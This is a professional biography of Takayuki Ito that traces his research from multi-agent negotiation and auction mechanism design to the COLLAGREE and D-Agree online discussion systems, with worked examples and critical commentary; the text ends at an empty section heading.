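# Takayuki Ito: a professional biography, from multi-agent negotiation research to Kyoto University

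## Education and first posts, to 2005

Takayuki Ito (伊藤孝行) is a Japanese computer scientist who has been a professor at Kyoto University's Graduate School of Informatics since October 2020. His research began in the late 1990s with programs that bargain with one another on behalf of their users. He later drew on that work to develop programs that help people reach agreement, including D-Agree, an online discussion system in which a program acts as facilitator. In his English biography, Ito gives his research question as "Why and how can people reach and build a consensus?"

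### Programs that bargain

In this field, an agent is a program that acts on its own toward goals, often on behalf of a person. A multi-agent system is a group of agents, sometimes with people among them, that cooperate, compete or bargain. Automated negotiation is bargaining between agents under fixed rules.

Suppose a print shop wants to buy a used press from a dealer, and each has an agent negotiate the price and delivery date. Each agent has a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome by how much the agent's owner values it. The press is worth 100 (in thousands of yen) to the shop if it arrives in three weeks and 115 if it arrives in one, and the shop's utility is that value minus the price. The dealer's costs are 80 for slow delivery and 85 for fast, and the dealer's utility is the price minus the cost. A price of 90 with slow delivery gives each side 10. A price of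 97 with fast delivery gives the shop 18 and the dealer 12, so both do better, because faster delivery is worth 15 more to the shop and costs the dealer only 5 more. But neither agent knows the other's figures, so they need a procedure for exchanging offers to find the better deal.

The agents also need a reason to be honest. Suppose both report their price limits to a neutral program, which picks the delivery date with the widest gap between the limits and sets the price halfway between them. If the shop's agent honestly reports 115 and the seller's agent 85, the price is 100 and each side gains 15. If the shop's agent understates its limits by 10, the price falls to 95 and the shop gains 20. But if both agents misstate their limits by 20 in their own favor, the limits no longer overlap, and they lose a sale that would have brought a joint gain of 30. Mechanism design is the study of how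 to write the rules of an auction, vote or negotiation so that self-interested parties still produce a good outcome, ideally because honesty is in their own interest.

### Nagoya and the doctoral thesis

Ito earned a bachelor's degree in 1995, a master's in 1997 and a doctorate in engineering in March 2000, all from Nagoya Institute of Technology (NITech), a national university. Toramatsu Shintani supervised him from his undergraduate years onward and co-wrote most of his early papers. The oldest entry on his page in the computer-science bibliography dblp (*Takayuki Ito 0001*) is a 1997 paper with Shintani on persuasion among agents, which they presented at IJCAI, the main international conference on artificial intelligence.

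From January 1999 to March 2001 Ito held a fellowship from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS), later in that period as a postdoc. The fellowship came with a small grant for research on cooperation protocols. It was worth ¥900,000 a year for two years, according to its entry, *マルチエージェントシステムにおける協調プロトコルとその応用に関する研究*, in KAKEN, the public database of Japan's main competitive research grants (KAKENHI).

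Ito's thesis, *意思決定支援のためのマルチエージェントの協調機構とその応用に関する研究* (roughly, "Cooperation mechanisms among multiple agents for decision support, and their applications"), dates from January 2000 (Ito, 2000). In it he took a practical view of artificial intelligence, comparing it to building a jet without waiting for a full account of how birds fly. The problem he studied arises because an agent that represents its user faithfully is selfish by design. A group of such agents will deadlock unless some of them give way, but an agent that gives way too easily no longer represents its user. Ito described this as a trade-off between reaching a consensus and reflecting the users' preferences.

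Existing systems mostly let their agents vote. Ito rejected voting because of its paradoxes (three voters can, as a group, prefer A to B, B to C and C to A). He proposed persuasion instead, which he defined narrowly as one agent sending a message and the receiving agent revising its own preferences until it can accept the proposal. He set three conditions: the agents should not reveal more of their users' preferences than necessary, they should not impose choices that users dislike, and nobody should compare one user's utility with another's. The last condition rules out adding users' utilities together, which is possible in the print-shop example because both sides count in yen.

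His first application was the Group Choice Design Support System (GCDSS), which helps a group choose one of several options. Each member uses the Analytic Hierarchy Process, a method that breaks a decision into criteria and has the member compare two items at a time. For a trip abroad, the criteria might be fun, safety and cost, and the member judges how much more one matters than another. The method converts these judgments into weights and ranks the destinations. The agents then negotiate using the rankings.

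Ito argued that an agent could adjust its user's preferences without betraying the user, because the judgments behind them are imprecise. Someone who calls safety "somewhat" more important than cost could as easily have picked the next step on the scale. He therefore let an agent move each comparison by at most two steps, a range he supported with experiments, and had the system explain to users why their agent yielded. The result also depended on which agent did the persuading, so Ito had the agents run several negotiations in parallel, with each member's agent acting as persuader in one of them, and kept the result of the run with the most successful persuasions.

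In a later chapter, the agents negotiate without changing their preferences. They must agree on the running order of a meeting, and each has its own preferences about which talk goes in which slot. Two agents can trade, each accepting the other's favourite placement. An agent agrees only if the inconvenience of giving up a slot is no greater than the importance of the talk it gets placed. Ito ran 100 simulated trials with five agents and ten talks, in which a majority was enough to settle a slot. When 40 to 60 per cent of the slots were inconvenient for the agents, trading raised the success rate by about 20 per cent. He drew the importance of talks from 5 to 9 and the inconvenience of slots from 1 to 9, which made most swaps acceptable and so helped the result somewhat. He thought this realistic, and he also pointed out that the method can produce a schedule that could be improved for one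 agent without making another worse off.

In the conclusion of his 2000 thesis, Ito noted that many tools for group decisions were based on models of discussion such as IBIS (Issue-Based Information System), which sorts a debate into issues, positions and arguments. These tools supported the process from outside, while the users still did the arguing. Ito presented his agents as an advance because they could take over the decision itself. Many years later, D-Agree instead left the arguing to people and used an agent to keep the discussion going. Ito already had some interest in how people reach agreement, though. He listed *nemawashi*, the Japanese practice of sounding out colleagues privately before a formal decision, as future work because he thought research on negotiating agents had relied too heavily on Western ideas of individual rationality. He also looked forward to agents in household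 appliances settling disagreements over which television channel to watch.

### Agents as shoppers

The thesis's other application was for online auctions, which were then spreading fast. Ito counted more than 150 auction sites in the United States and nearly 30 in Japan, too many for any buyer to watch, and the same goods were often on several of them. A buyer who did not know the going rate also faced the winner's curse. When a product is worth about the same to everyone, the winner tends to be whoever overestimated its value the most.

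BiddingBot, his answer, put one bidder agent on each site and a leader agent in the middle. The bidder agents first collected prices from all the sites, so that the user could see the market rate and set a maximum. Then they watched the bidding. Ito had observed that prices rise more slowly as an auction nears its end, so an agent proposed a bid once the rate of increase on its site dropped below a threshold. If another agent already held the top bid elsewhere, the two had to work out which bid to keep, because the user wanted one item and not two. They compared expected utilities:

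expected utility = (user's maximum − bid) × chance of winning with that bid

For a user willing to pay up to ¥50,000 for a computer, a bid of ¥40,000 with a 50 per cent chance of success scores 5,000, and a bid of ¥30,000 with a 40 per cent chance scores 8,000, so the agents would withdraw the first bid and place the second. If a site did not allow withdrawals, the leader agent refused the new bid. BiddingBot also asked the user's permission before every bid, because Ito regarded it as a decision aid and did not want it to decide alone.

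Ito published BiddingBot at a multi-agent conference in 2000 with Shintani, Naoki Fukuta and Katia Sycara. Its weak point is how it estimates the chance of winning. Ito had no way to calculate this chance, so he used two simple curves that rise with time, an optimistic one for sites that allowed withdrawal and a cautious one for the rest. He tested BiddingBot in three simulated auctions with randomly rising prices, and it bid just above the lowest of the three. The test shows that the coordination worked, but it did not include rivals who react, as a real market would. Ito also asked what would happen if every buyer used such a system, but left the question open.

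### Southern California and JAIST

From April 2000 to January 2001, Ito was a visiting researcher at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute, in the group of Milind Tambe, who worked on teams of agents. dblp lists one joint paper from the visit, a short 2001 note by Ranjit Nair, Ito, Tambe and Stacy Marsella on task allocation in RoboCup Rescue, a simulated disaster in which teams of agents must divide up the rescue work. The agents in RoboCup Rescue share a goal, so the difficulty is coordination, whereas in most of Ito's other work of the period the agents' interests conflict.

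In April 2001 he became an associate professor at the Center for Knowledge Science of the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (JAIST), where he stayed until March 2003. According to KAKEN's record of a 2001 KAKENHI grant, *WWWに基づく電子商取引支援のためのエージェント間の協調機構とその応用*, he first worked there on cooperation among agents for web commerce, for both buyers and sellers. For buyers, he developed BiddingBot further. For sellers, Ito, Hattori and Shintani (2001), in *A Cooperation Mechanism among Seller Agents based on Exchanging Goods*, had agents swap goods on the condition that neither party ended up worse off. Hattori, Ito and Shintani (2003), in *A Negotiation Method among Agents based on Exchanging Goods*, applied the idea to E-GarageSale, a peer-to-peer market in which the participants' computers deal with each other directly.

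The third strand of the 2001 grant, mechanism design, proved the most durable. Ito worked on it with Makoto Yokoo and Shigeo Matsubara. They studied auctions in which some bidders know more about the goods than others. If a painting may be a forgery, for example, and only experts can tell, an amateur's valuation depends on a fact known only to rivals, who have good reason to conceal it or mislead. Economists call this asymmetric information, here about "nature's selection", meaning a fact about the goods that chance has settled and no bidder controls. The three researchers designed an auction in which, as KAKEN records, truthful reporting is a dominant strategy, meaning that it serves each bidder best whatever the others do. This is a much stronger property than anything in the thesis, where the case for persuasion rested on simulations and trial use. AAMAS, the leading conference on multi-agent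 systems, accepted the paper for 2002.

Two sequels, at AAMAS in 2003 and 2004, dealt with combinatorial auctions, in which bidders may bid on bundles of goods as well as single items. The first assumed that each expert can judge only one of the goods, and the second relaxed that assumption. Ito also worked with Tokuro Matsuo on reverse auctions, in which sellers compete by lowering their prices. They studied what happens when the buyer names the sellers who may take part, and how well this rule resists collusion.

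### Return to Nagoya

Ito then returned to NITech as an associate professor, very probably in April 2003. His own Japanese biography gives that date, but his English one gives April 2004, and his current Kyoto page, *Takayuki Ito*, also gives 2004. The grant database KAKEN supports the earlier date. Its entry *ITO Takayuki* places him at NITech for both 2003 and 2004, and the Japanese fiscal year 2003 ended in March 2004, before the arrival date in the English biography. The English biography also leaves an unexplained gap of a year after JAIST.

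His next KAKENHI grant provided ¥3.4 million over those two years. KAKEN's *電子商取引支援のための人間とソフトウェアエージェントの協調機構とその応用* describes a project on cooperation between people and software agents in electronic commerce. The project produced Baraza, a shopping system based on BiddingBot that could search for presents, and a way to edit web pages directly from an ordinary browser, which won an encouragement award at the national convention of the Information Processing Society of Japan. Ito and his colleagues also did theoretical work on group buying, where buyers join together to earn a volume discount and the main difficulty is forming the groups efficiently. Another algorithm looked for signs of fraudulent bidding in combinatorial auctions. His work in these years centred on commerce, but he also published with Matsuo and Shintani on teaching economics by simulation, and with Hiromitsu Hattori and others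 on rosters for nurses.

Ito's best-known honour of the period came from the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), a government body that pays individuals to develop unusual software and lets its project managers name the best of them "Super Creators". For the first half of fiscal 2004, IPA's *2004年度上期【未踏本体】「スーパークリエータ」* lists 328 applications, 40 funded projects and 15 Super Creators, including Ito and his former supervisor, Shintani, both under the project manager Kyoji Umemura. The 15 people represent 14 projects, so two of them shared one, probably Ito and Shintani. IPA's list does not name their software. Ito and Shintani wrote a 2004 paper with Umemura about MiNet, a peer-to-peer system for sharing information, but this is only weak evidence that MiNet was the funded project.

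Ito received the IPA award in May 2005, according to *ITO Takayuki*, Nagoya Institute of Technology's record of his work. The following month, the Japan Society for Software Science and Technology gave its paper award to Ito, Yokoo and Matsubara, who together wrote the work on auctions for experts and amateurs. Ito had been on a research visit to Harvard since March.

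## Auctions, negotiation and the visits to Harvard and MIT, 2005 to 2010

From March 2005 to February 2006, Ito was a visitor at Harvard in the group of David Parkes, a computer scientist who works on mechanism design. From September 2005 he also visited MIT's Center for Coordination Science, part of the Sloan School of Management. His hosts there were Thomas Malone, who studies how people and computers coordinate their work, and Mark Klein, a researcher on negotiation and group decisions.

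He later returned to Malone and Klein for a longer visit, at the centre's successor, the Center for Collective Intelligence. The visit ended in March 2010. Ito says it began in September 2008, but Nagoya Institute of Technology gives April 2008. A two-year fellowship from the Toyota Physical and Chemical Research Institute began that April, so the university may have recorded both under the same date.

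### Bids that depend on other bids

In Ito's earlier auctions for experts and amateurs, only the experts' knowledge could change other bidders' valuations. Ito and Parkes later studied the harder problem of what economists call interdependent values, where any bidder's knowledge can change the others' valuations. Their example is an auction for a case of vintage wine. Some bidders have tasted similar wines, some have read reviews and some are novices, and most would change their valuations if they knew what the others know.

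The auctioneer could ask all the bidders to report what they know and then work out what the wine is worth to each of them. Ito's earlier auctions did roughly this, but it requires everyone to agree on a language for describing the quality of wine. Ito and Parkes, in *Instantiating the Contingent Bids Model of Truthful Interdependent Value Auctions*, instead built on an idea from the economists Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin, who let a bidder say, in effect, "if she bids x, I will bid y". Ito and Parkes gave these contingent bids a definite form:

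bidder's value = stand-alone value + sum of (weight × value) over the other bidders

A short Japanese version by 伊藤 (Ito) and Parkes has a worked example with three companies. Company H bids 50 plus 0.3 times B's value plus 0.5 times M's. Company B bids 60 plus 0.4 times H's value plus 0.4 times M's, and company M bids a flat 70. The auctioneer finds the values that fit all three bids, which are 126.6 for H, 138.6 for B and 70 for M, so B wins.

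B pays 121.4, the lowest flat bid with which it would still have won. This is less than H's 126.6 because H's value depends partly on B's and falls when B bids less, until the two are equal at 121.4. B cannot lower the price by misreporting its value, since the price depends only on the other companies' bids. But honesty is B's best policy only if the others are honest too, because B's value is calculated from theirs. In the 2002 auction, honesty had been a dominant strategy, which is a stronger guarantee.

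The calculation also needs a limit on the weights. If two bidders each offered 10 more than the other's value, no pair of values would fit both bids. Ito and Parkes proved that there is always exactly one solution if each bidder's weights add up to less than 1. The auctioneer can find it by starting from any values and applying the bids repeatedly. A bidder still has to know how its own value depends on the others' values, and the bid can express that relationship only if it is linear.

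Selling several goods at once proved more difficult, even though Ito and Parkes assumed that each bidder wanted just one particular bundle. If the auctioneer picks the set of winners with the highest total value, a bidder can sometimes gain by understating its own value. In one of their examples, a bidder can win only together with a partner, against a rival pair. Both rivals value their goods more when the bidder's value is higher, but the partner does not. A higher bid therefore helps the rivals more than the bidder's own side, and past a certain point it makes the bidder lose. To solve this, Ito and Parkes gave up the highest total. Their auctioneer ranks the bids by value, adjusted for the size of the bundle, and accepts them in order as long as the goods are still available. This makes honest bidding safe again, but in the worst case the total value is the best possible total divided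 by the square root of the number of goods. With 16 goods, that is a quarter of the best possible total.

They also studied the seller's income from a single item. They added a dummy bidder to act as a reserve price, gave some bidders' values more weight than others', and searched for the settings that earned the most over thousands of simulated auctions. Revenue rose, but the auctions became somewhat less efficient because the item could go unsold or go to someone who valued it less. Most of the gain disappeared with five or more bidders.

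This paper won the Best Paper Award at AAMAS 2006, held in Hakodate that May. AAMAS (2006) lists it among the winners, with Ito and Parkes as its two authors. Constantin, Ito and Parkes (2007) continued the work in *Online Auctions for Bidders with Interdependent Values*, which dealt with bidders who come and go while the auction is running. Six years later, Robu, Parkes and colleagues, including Ito, returned to the problem of several goods in *Efficient Interdependent Value Combinatorial Auctions with Single Minded Bidders* and identified restrictions on the bids that make the efficient version workable.

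### Contracts whose issues affect one another

At MIT, Ito worked on negotiation with Klein and Hiromitsu Hattori, his co-author on the earlier work on seller agents. Most research on contracts with several issues assumed that the issues were independent, so that an agent could score each one separately and add up the scores. In *Multi-issue Negotiation Protocol for Agents* (2007), the three argued that the issues in real contracts often depend on each other. Engineers negotiating over the design of a car, for example, cannot add the value of a carburettor to the value of an engine, because the value of each depends on how well it fits the other.

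They described an agent's preferences as a list of constraints. A constraint covers a range of values on one or more issues and has a weight. A contract, which fixes a value for every issue, satisfies the constraint if it falls within those ranges. The agent's utility is the sum of the weights of all the constraints that the contract satisfies:

u(s) = Σ w(c), over every constraint c that contract s satisfies

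Suppose a car maker and a supplier negotiate over the size of an engine and the size of its carburettor, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The car maker gets 40 if both sizes are 1 or 2, 90 if both are 4 or 5, and another 10 if the engine is at least size 2. The supplier gets 50 if both sizes are 1 or 2, 70 if both are 4 or 5, and another 10 if the carburettor is no larger than size 2.

| Engine | Carburettor | Car maker | Supplier | Total |
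|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 50 | 60 | 110 |
| 3 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 4 | 100 | 70 | 170 |

If the two sides start from size 2 for both parts, they are stuck. A side normally concedes by accepting something slightly worse for itself because it is better for the other side, but here no single step makes either side better off. Changing only one part does not help, however large the change. Both sides would gain from moving to size 4 for both parts, but they can get there only by changing the two parts together. If the issues were independent, the two sides could improve the contract one issue at a time.

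The protocol avoids this problem by having each agent search its own preferences before anyone makes an offer. Each agent first picks contracts at random. The car maker might pick engine 5 with carburettor 3, and engine 1 with carburettor 3. It then improves each one by simulated annealing, a search that makes small changes and keeps those that help, but early on also accepts some that make the contract worse, so that it does not get stuck on a minor peak. The first contract leads to a peak worth 100 and the second to one worth 50.

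The agent then turns each peak above a minimum utility into a bid. A bid covers all the contracts that satisfy the same constraints as the peak, and gives their value to the agent. Here the car maker bids 100 for any contract with both sizes at 4 or 5, and 50 for engine 2 with carburettor 1 or 2. The supplier bids 70 for both sizes at 4 or 5, and 60 for both at 1 or 2. A mediator takes one bid from each agent and checks whether they overlap. Two of the four combinations overlap, with totals of 170 and 110, so the mediator picks a contract from the one worth 170. The agents don't have to pass through the bad contracts in between or show the mediator their full preferences.

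Ito and colleagues tested the protocol on randomly generated preferences with up to ten issues and ten possible values per issue, giving as many as ten billion possible contracts. They compared it with a mediator who proposes small changes to a draft and keeps those that every agent accepts. When the issues were independent, the mediator method came close to the highest possible total utility. When they were interdependent, it reached only about 40 per cent of that total with ten issues, while the bidding protocol did much better and often came close to the maximum. The mediator method was a weak comparison, because it gets stuck as in the example. The researchers estimated the highest possible total by simulated annealing, as there were too many contracts to check every one.

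The protocol's main weakness is the number of bid combinations the mediator must search. It could handle about 6.4 million, which allows about 50 bids each for four agents but only four each for ten. With so few bids, the agents may find no overlap and reach no deal, even when a good contract exists. An agent can also miss a narrow peak in its utility when it samples contracts. The mediator also relies on the values the agents state, so dishonest agents can make the result worse.

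Much of the group's later work tried to fix these problems. Hattori, Klein and Ito (2007) had the agents and the mediator narrow down the possible contracts in several phases, which made negotiations among as many as ten agents feasible. In *A Preliminary result on a representative-based multi-round protocol for multi-issue negotiations*, Katsuhide Fujita (then at NITech), Ito and Klein (2008) addressed the agents' private information, which they said earlier work had neglected. Their method has a few representatives do part of the negotiating for the group. It cut the computation and worked with more agents, but Fujita (2010) noted that it still could not handle enough issues. Fujita, Ito and Klein later split large contracts into groups of related issues and studied agents that exaggerate.

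Hattori had meanwhile moved to Kyoto University. *A Multi-Issue Negotiation Protocol Among Nonlinear Utility Agents* (Ito, Klein and Hattori, 2008), a book version of the protocol paper, lists Hattori's address as the Department of Social Informatics, which Ito joined twelve years later.

### Electronic business and the honours of 2007

Back in Nagoya, Ito led a KAKENHI project on electronic business from 2006 to 2009. According to KAKEN, the project received ¥18.58 million in total, more than five times his previous grant. His co-investigators included his earlier co-authors Yokoo, Matsubara, Matsuo and Fukuta.

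The project's theoretical work covered the interdependent-value auctions and the negotiation protocols. On the practical side, the group built one system to recommend products that suit a buyer's aim, one to estimate how far to trust people in online auctions, and one to allocate tasks within franchise businesses. They reported that the systems worked well in experiments. In the last four months of 2007, Ito and two colleagues applied for patents on recommending books by the reader's purpose, products from web chat, and clothes to suit the user's situation. Ito also took part in Yokoo's projects, including one on mechanism design for information networks, which Japan's National Institute of Informatics (NII) dates to 2008–2012.

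In April 2007, after the AAMAS award, Japan's Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology gave Ito its Young Scientists' Prize. The following month the Information Processing Society of Japan gave him its fiscal 2006 Nagao special prize, named after the computer scientist Makoto Nagao.

### The negotiation competition

Researchers in automated negotiation usually tested their agents on problems of their own, so it was hard to tell whose agent was better. In 2010 Delft University of Technology and Bar-Ilan University started the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), in which teams submit agents that bargain against each other. In *CfP*, Tykhonov (2010) invited entries for two-party "closed" negotiation over several issues, in which neither agent knows the other's preferences. The agents exchange offers on a shared platform called Genius, which can run single negotiations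 or tournaments. In the first year each agent had three minutes.

Seven teams entered, and NITech won with AgentK, a program developed by Shogo Kawaguchi, Fujita and Ito. AgentK used the offers it had received to estimate the best deal the opponent was likely to accept, and gradually lowered its demands towards that level. According to *The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition 2010 2015*, by Baarslag, Aydoğan and colleagues, NITech organised the 2011 competition as the previous winner. That year's rules introduced a discount factor, which made a deal worth less the longer it took to reach, so an agent that simply held out until the deadline got a less valuable deal. Ito also co-authored the detailed analysis of the results, *Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (2012).

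Ito helped connect the competition with research on harder negotiations. He and Minjie Zhang of the University of Wollongong were among the organising chairs of the workshop on Agent-based Complex Automated Negotiations (ACAN). From 2010 ACAN cooperated closely with the competition, and in 2011 the finalists explained their agents in a special session there. The negotiations in the early contests were much simpler than the contract negotiations Ito had studied with Klein and Hattori. Nonlinear utilities and very large sets of possible contracts became the theme in 2014, according to the competition's own list.

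In 2017 Jonker, Aydoğan, Ito and colleagues reported in *Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC)* that researchers were using the contest as a benchmark for their work. Ito sat on the scientific advisory board of the 17th edition in 2026, and ANAC lists Klein among the organisers of a supply chain league that year. ANAC plans to hold the next edition in Kyoto in August 2027, alongside IJCAI.

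### Klein and large-scale discussion

Klein also studied how very large groups can discuss a question online without losing good ideas among thousands of posts. In his system, the Deliberatorium, participants build a shared map of questions, answers and arguments, much like IBIS, which Ito had discussed in his thesis. In 2007 Klein and Malone, who was also interested in the problem, wrote about large-scale online argument on global problems.

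Ito knew this work. *Representative-based Protocol for Multiple Interdependent Issue Negotiation Problems*, a chapter by Fujita, Ito and Klein, cites Malone and Klein's 2007 paper and lists large-scale argument, electronic commerce and car design as possible uses for negotiating agents. Ito gave MIT as his affiliation in that chapter. In 2017 the same three researchers wrote a paper that dblp lists as "Enabling Large Scale Deliberation Using Ideation and Negotiation-Support Agents".

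Klein spent March and April 2017 as a visiting professor in Ito's laboratory at NITech, where he taught and did research on social computing. In 2018 he made two three-month visits to the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), where, by his own account, he worked on automated negotiation, including in supply chains. Ito had a visiting post at AIST's artificial intelligence centre at the time, so the two probably had some contact, though Klein does not mention Ito in connection with those visits.

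MIT more likely strengthened Ito's interest in public discussion than started it, since his thesis had already discussed IBIS and listed *nemawashi* as future work. The timing does suggest that Klein and Malone influenced him. He began the work that led to COLLAGREE around the end of his second MIT visit, and the citation shows that he had the idea in mind. MIT also gave him colleagues who were working on public discussion at a much larger scale.

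## Online public discussion in Nagoya, 2009 to 2020

In October 2009, during his second stay at MIT, Ito began a project on software that helps large groups work together. PRESTO, a Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST) programme for individual researchers, funded it. According to JST's *Development of Collective Collaboration Support Systems based on Multi-Agent Negotiation and Cooperation*, he planned to build systems for collaborative design and reaching a consensus, and to test them in the real world. The project ended in March 2011 because Japan's Cabinet Office had chosen him for its Funding Program for Next Generation World-Leading Researchers (NEXT).

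NEXT gave Ito ¥152 million from February 2011 to March 2014, about eight times the grant for his electronic business project. The programme classed his work as green innovation. In his project summary, Ito argued that society wastes energy because people have improved its systems piece by piece, without using computer networks to coordinate the whole. He therefore modelled traffic and electricity as agents that cooperate and negotiate. Drivers shared information about expected traffic, and their agents negotiated over routes. Simulations on a simple grid of streets showed less congestion because the cars spread over more of the roads. The group also ran a large simulation of Barcelona. For electricity, Ito studied scoring rules for demand, which generally reward people for accurate forecasts. The electricity results also came from simulations.

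NEXT also helped pay for COLLAGREE, an online discussion system that Ito's group tested with the public in the programme's last winter. From then on, most of his large projects were about discussion.

### The 2013 town meeting

The city of Nagoya held town meetings in each ward about a new long-term plan it was preparing. More than half of those who came were 60 or older, and only some attendees got to speak. After three months of preparation with city officials, Ito's group ran an online town meeting from 19 November to 3 December 2013. Nine volunteers from the Facilitators Association of Japan led the discussion of four themes, including disaster safety and the urban environment.

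*A Development of Consensus Support System COLLAGREE and A Pilot Study* (Imi, Ito and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that looked much like an ordinary message board. Unlike Klein's Deliberatorium, it let people write freely, because in the group's experience this produced fresher ideas. To help facilitators, the software estimated whether each reply agreed or disagreed with the post above it, displayed the most prominent keywords, and offered stock phrases for common workshop situations.

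The trial attracted 266 registered participants and 1,151 opinions, though *A Large-scale Consensus Support System called COLLAGREE based on Online Facilitation Functions* (Imi, Ito and colleagues, 2015) gives the number of participants as 264. Ito often compared the 1,151 opinions with the 463 from earlier face-to-face town meetings, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of COLLAGREE. The site was open day and night for two weeks, while people at a meeting take turns for a couple of hours. One person could post many times, and the mayor had announced the trial in newspapers and on television. To measure COLLAGREE's own effect, the group would have needed a second forum on the same themes, such as a plain message board with no facilitators. The trial attracted more people in their twenties, thirties and forties than the ward meetings did, but other online forums might have done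 so too.

The participants thought highly of the facilitators. In the group's survey, 97 per cent said that an online discussion on this scale needed a facilitator to pull the opinions together. The facilitators agreed, but 88 per cent found the job hard online. One facilitator could not tell how many people were logged in, and so whether a conversation was possible. Another wanted to see what the silent participants were doing, since understanding them is a large part of a facilitator's work. The display of agreement and disagreement received low ratings, partly because many threads never became long enough for clear sides to form.

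### Points, deadlines and flaming

Ito became a full professor at NITech in April 2014. That month he began a three-year project, with ¥3.51 million from KAKENHI, to make the facilitators' work easier. His partners were Eizo Hideshima and Takanori Ito, NITech colleagues from civil engineering who had worked on the Nagoya trial. According to KAKEN's *Implementation and application of consensus support systems based on facilitator supporting agents*, they developed a diagram of the discussion's branches and a system of points to encourage participants.

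Ito applied his earlier work on incentives to the points system. Participants earned points for posting and replying, and more when others replied to them or agreed with them. If someone agreed with a comment, the comments above it in the thread also earned points, since they had helped to bring about the agreement. A later version also varied the points by the stage of the discussion. Each new noun in a post earned 0.7 points at the beginning, when the facilitators wanted variety, and 0.3 at the end, when they wanted people to converge. Over the same period, the weight on keywords already in the discussion rose from 20 to 30. A post that broke a silence of more than three hours earned ten extra points.

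In 2016 the group also ran a test in which it encouraged 124 students and local officials from Aichi, the prefecture around Nagoya, to log in during set hours called "core times". Posts and views roughly doubled on the two days with core times. But one core time fell in the last two hours of the first phase and the other on the final day of discussion, so part of the increase may have come from people hurrying to meet a deadline.

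Ito was most pleased that none of the trials had suffered from flaming, the exchange of abuse that ruins many online forums. *Toward Agent-based Large-scale Decision Support System* (2018) reports more than ten trials without any. Malone had observed that successful crowd projects such as Wikipedia also have some hierarchy, and Ito proposed that the facilitators provided it in his trials. Participants knew that someone was watching, which may have restrained them. Other possible reasons Ito listed were that people had registered under their real names, although only the administrators could see them, and that the topics invited cooperation. All the trials had facilitators, so they cannot show which explanation is right. Ito planned controlled experiments with social psychologists to find out.

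### The 2016 research statement

In *Future large-scale online collaboration and negotiation*, Ito (2016) wrote that online direct democracy was likely to become one of the next forms of public forum. Even professional facilitators had never handled such large discussions, so he aimed to build "automated facilitators" that could lead a group's discussion and decision. He acknowledged that this might seem a very big dream, but noted that negotiating agents could already reach agreements by themselves in predefined domains.

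Comparing public debate to automated negotiation understates the difficulty of the task. A negotiating agent starts with a utility function and a fixed set of possible contracts, whereas people in a public debate start without a list of options and may change their minds about what they want as they talk.

Beyond reading posts, Ito suggested using sensors and video to record people's movements and emotions in meetings, to learn which patterns lead to a consensus and give the group feedback while it is still talking. He also imagined programs that monitor how an entire social network changes, and wrote that it would become possible to manage and "control" such a network. He put "control" in quotation marks himself but did not explain how far it would go.

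He also did not discuss who would give permission for the monitoring, or who would decide where to steer the network. A facilitator is supposed to leave the outcome to the group, but controlling a network requires having some outcome in mind. The operator may also have an interest in the result, as a city government does when it consults people on its own plan. People who know a camera is recording their emotions may be less willing to disagree.

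Ito's group later took up some of these problems and set up a committee on the ethical, legal and social issues. In *Towards Smarter Democracy* (2019), Ito, Suzuki and colleagues acknowledged that a facilitating agent might be biased and proposed to study how much bias people would accept. They later ran controlled experiments on it. However, acceptance is a weak test because people may accept a bias they have not noticed.

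### Teaching an agent to facilitate

CREST, a JST programme that supports teams for about five years, funded the development of an automated facilitator. Ito's project ran from October 2015 to March 2021. In his annual report for 2018, he wrote that it aimed to build a system that could collect the opinions of millions of people and help them agree.

Three of his old collaborators on auctions and negotiation led groups in the project. Tokuro Matsuo, at the Advanced Institute of Industrial Technology in Tokyo, ran experiments that combined online discussion with live meetings. At one conference, the audience could debate online during a panel discussion, and the group reported that this increased audience participation and satisfaction. Katsuhide Fujita, by then at Tokyo University of Agriculture and Technology, worked on negotiation theory and on ways to display a discussion's structure.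 Naoki Fukuta of Shizuoka University was responsible for field trials based on social science and for storing ideas and arguments as reusable data.

Shun Shiramatsu, a colleague of Ito's at NITech, studied how a program could choose a facilitator's next move. He and Yuto Ikeda defined a move's utility as the number of replies it would attract, trained a program to predict that number, and had it pick the move with the highest prediction. Human facilitators often chose differently, so they were evidently not just trying to attract replies. Ito and Shiramatsu applied for a patent on the automated facilitator in 2018.

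To collect examples, the teams first held more than 50 discussions, from small ones on campus to large ones with the city of Nagoya, all with human facilitators. In the third year, Fujita's group looked into argumentation mining, which involves training programs to find the claims in a text and the reasons given for them. The results were promising, but the NITech group decided that claims and reasons were not enough for a facilitator, who also has to know which questions are still open. Ito therefore chose IBIS, in which these questions are the issues. D-Agree, the system they built around the new agent, labels the IBIS positions "ideas" and separates the arguments for them from those against.

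The group labelled 4,972 sentences from the recorded discussions by hand and used them to train a neural network. The network first picks out the sentences that matter and labels their parts, then works out which idea belongs to which issue. The group measured its accuracy with the F score, which combines the share of the network's labels that are right with the share of real cases it finds. If a discussion contains 100 issues and the network marks 100 passages as issues, 80 of them correctly, the F score is 0.8. D-Agree scored above 0.8 for issues, against a project target of 0.6.

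Ito and colleagues wrote that their scores were higher than the best in argumentation mining, but IBIS has only four simple categories, which makes the task easier. Agreement among the people who labelled the sentences was about 0.66, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of the program's answers that were counted as correct were debatable.

In the 2018 trial in Nagoya, for example, a participant wrote that the city needed to increase interest in Nagoya around the world. The agent labelled this as an issue. It then used a set of about 200 rules, which the group had compiled with professional facilitators, to ask what people could do to solve the problem. Someone suggested advertising on television. The agent labelled the suggestion as an idea, attached it to the issue, and asked what the action would require, recording this question as a new issue under the idea. A participant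 answered that the city could work with television production companies, and the agent added this as an idea under the new issue.

Two standard questions had turned a general complaint into something the city could try. The program needed no knowledge of television or tourism, and could have asked the same questions about almost any proposal. This generality also meant that it could not detect when a discussion had overlooked an important side of the subject. If it misclassified a joke as an idea, its next question would make no sense. The group chose this exchange as an example of success and acknowledged that there had also been failures.

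### D-Agree in Nagoya

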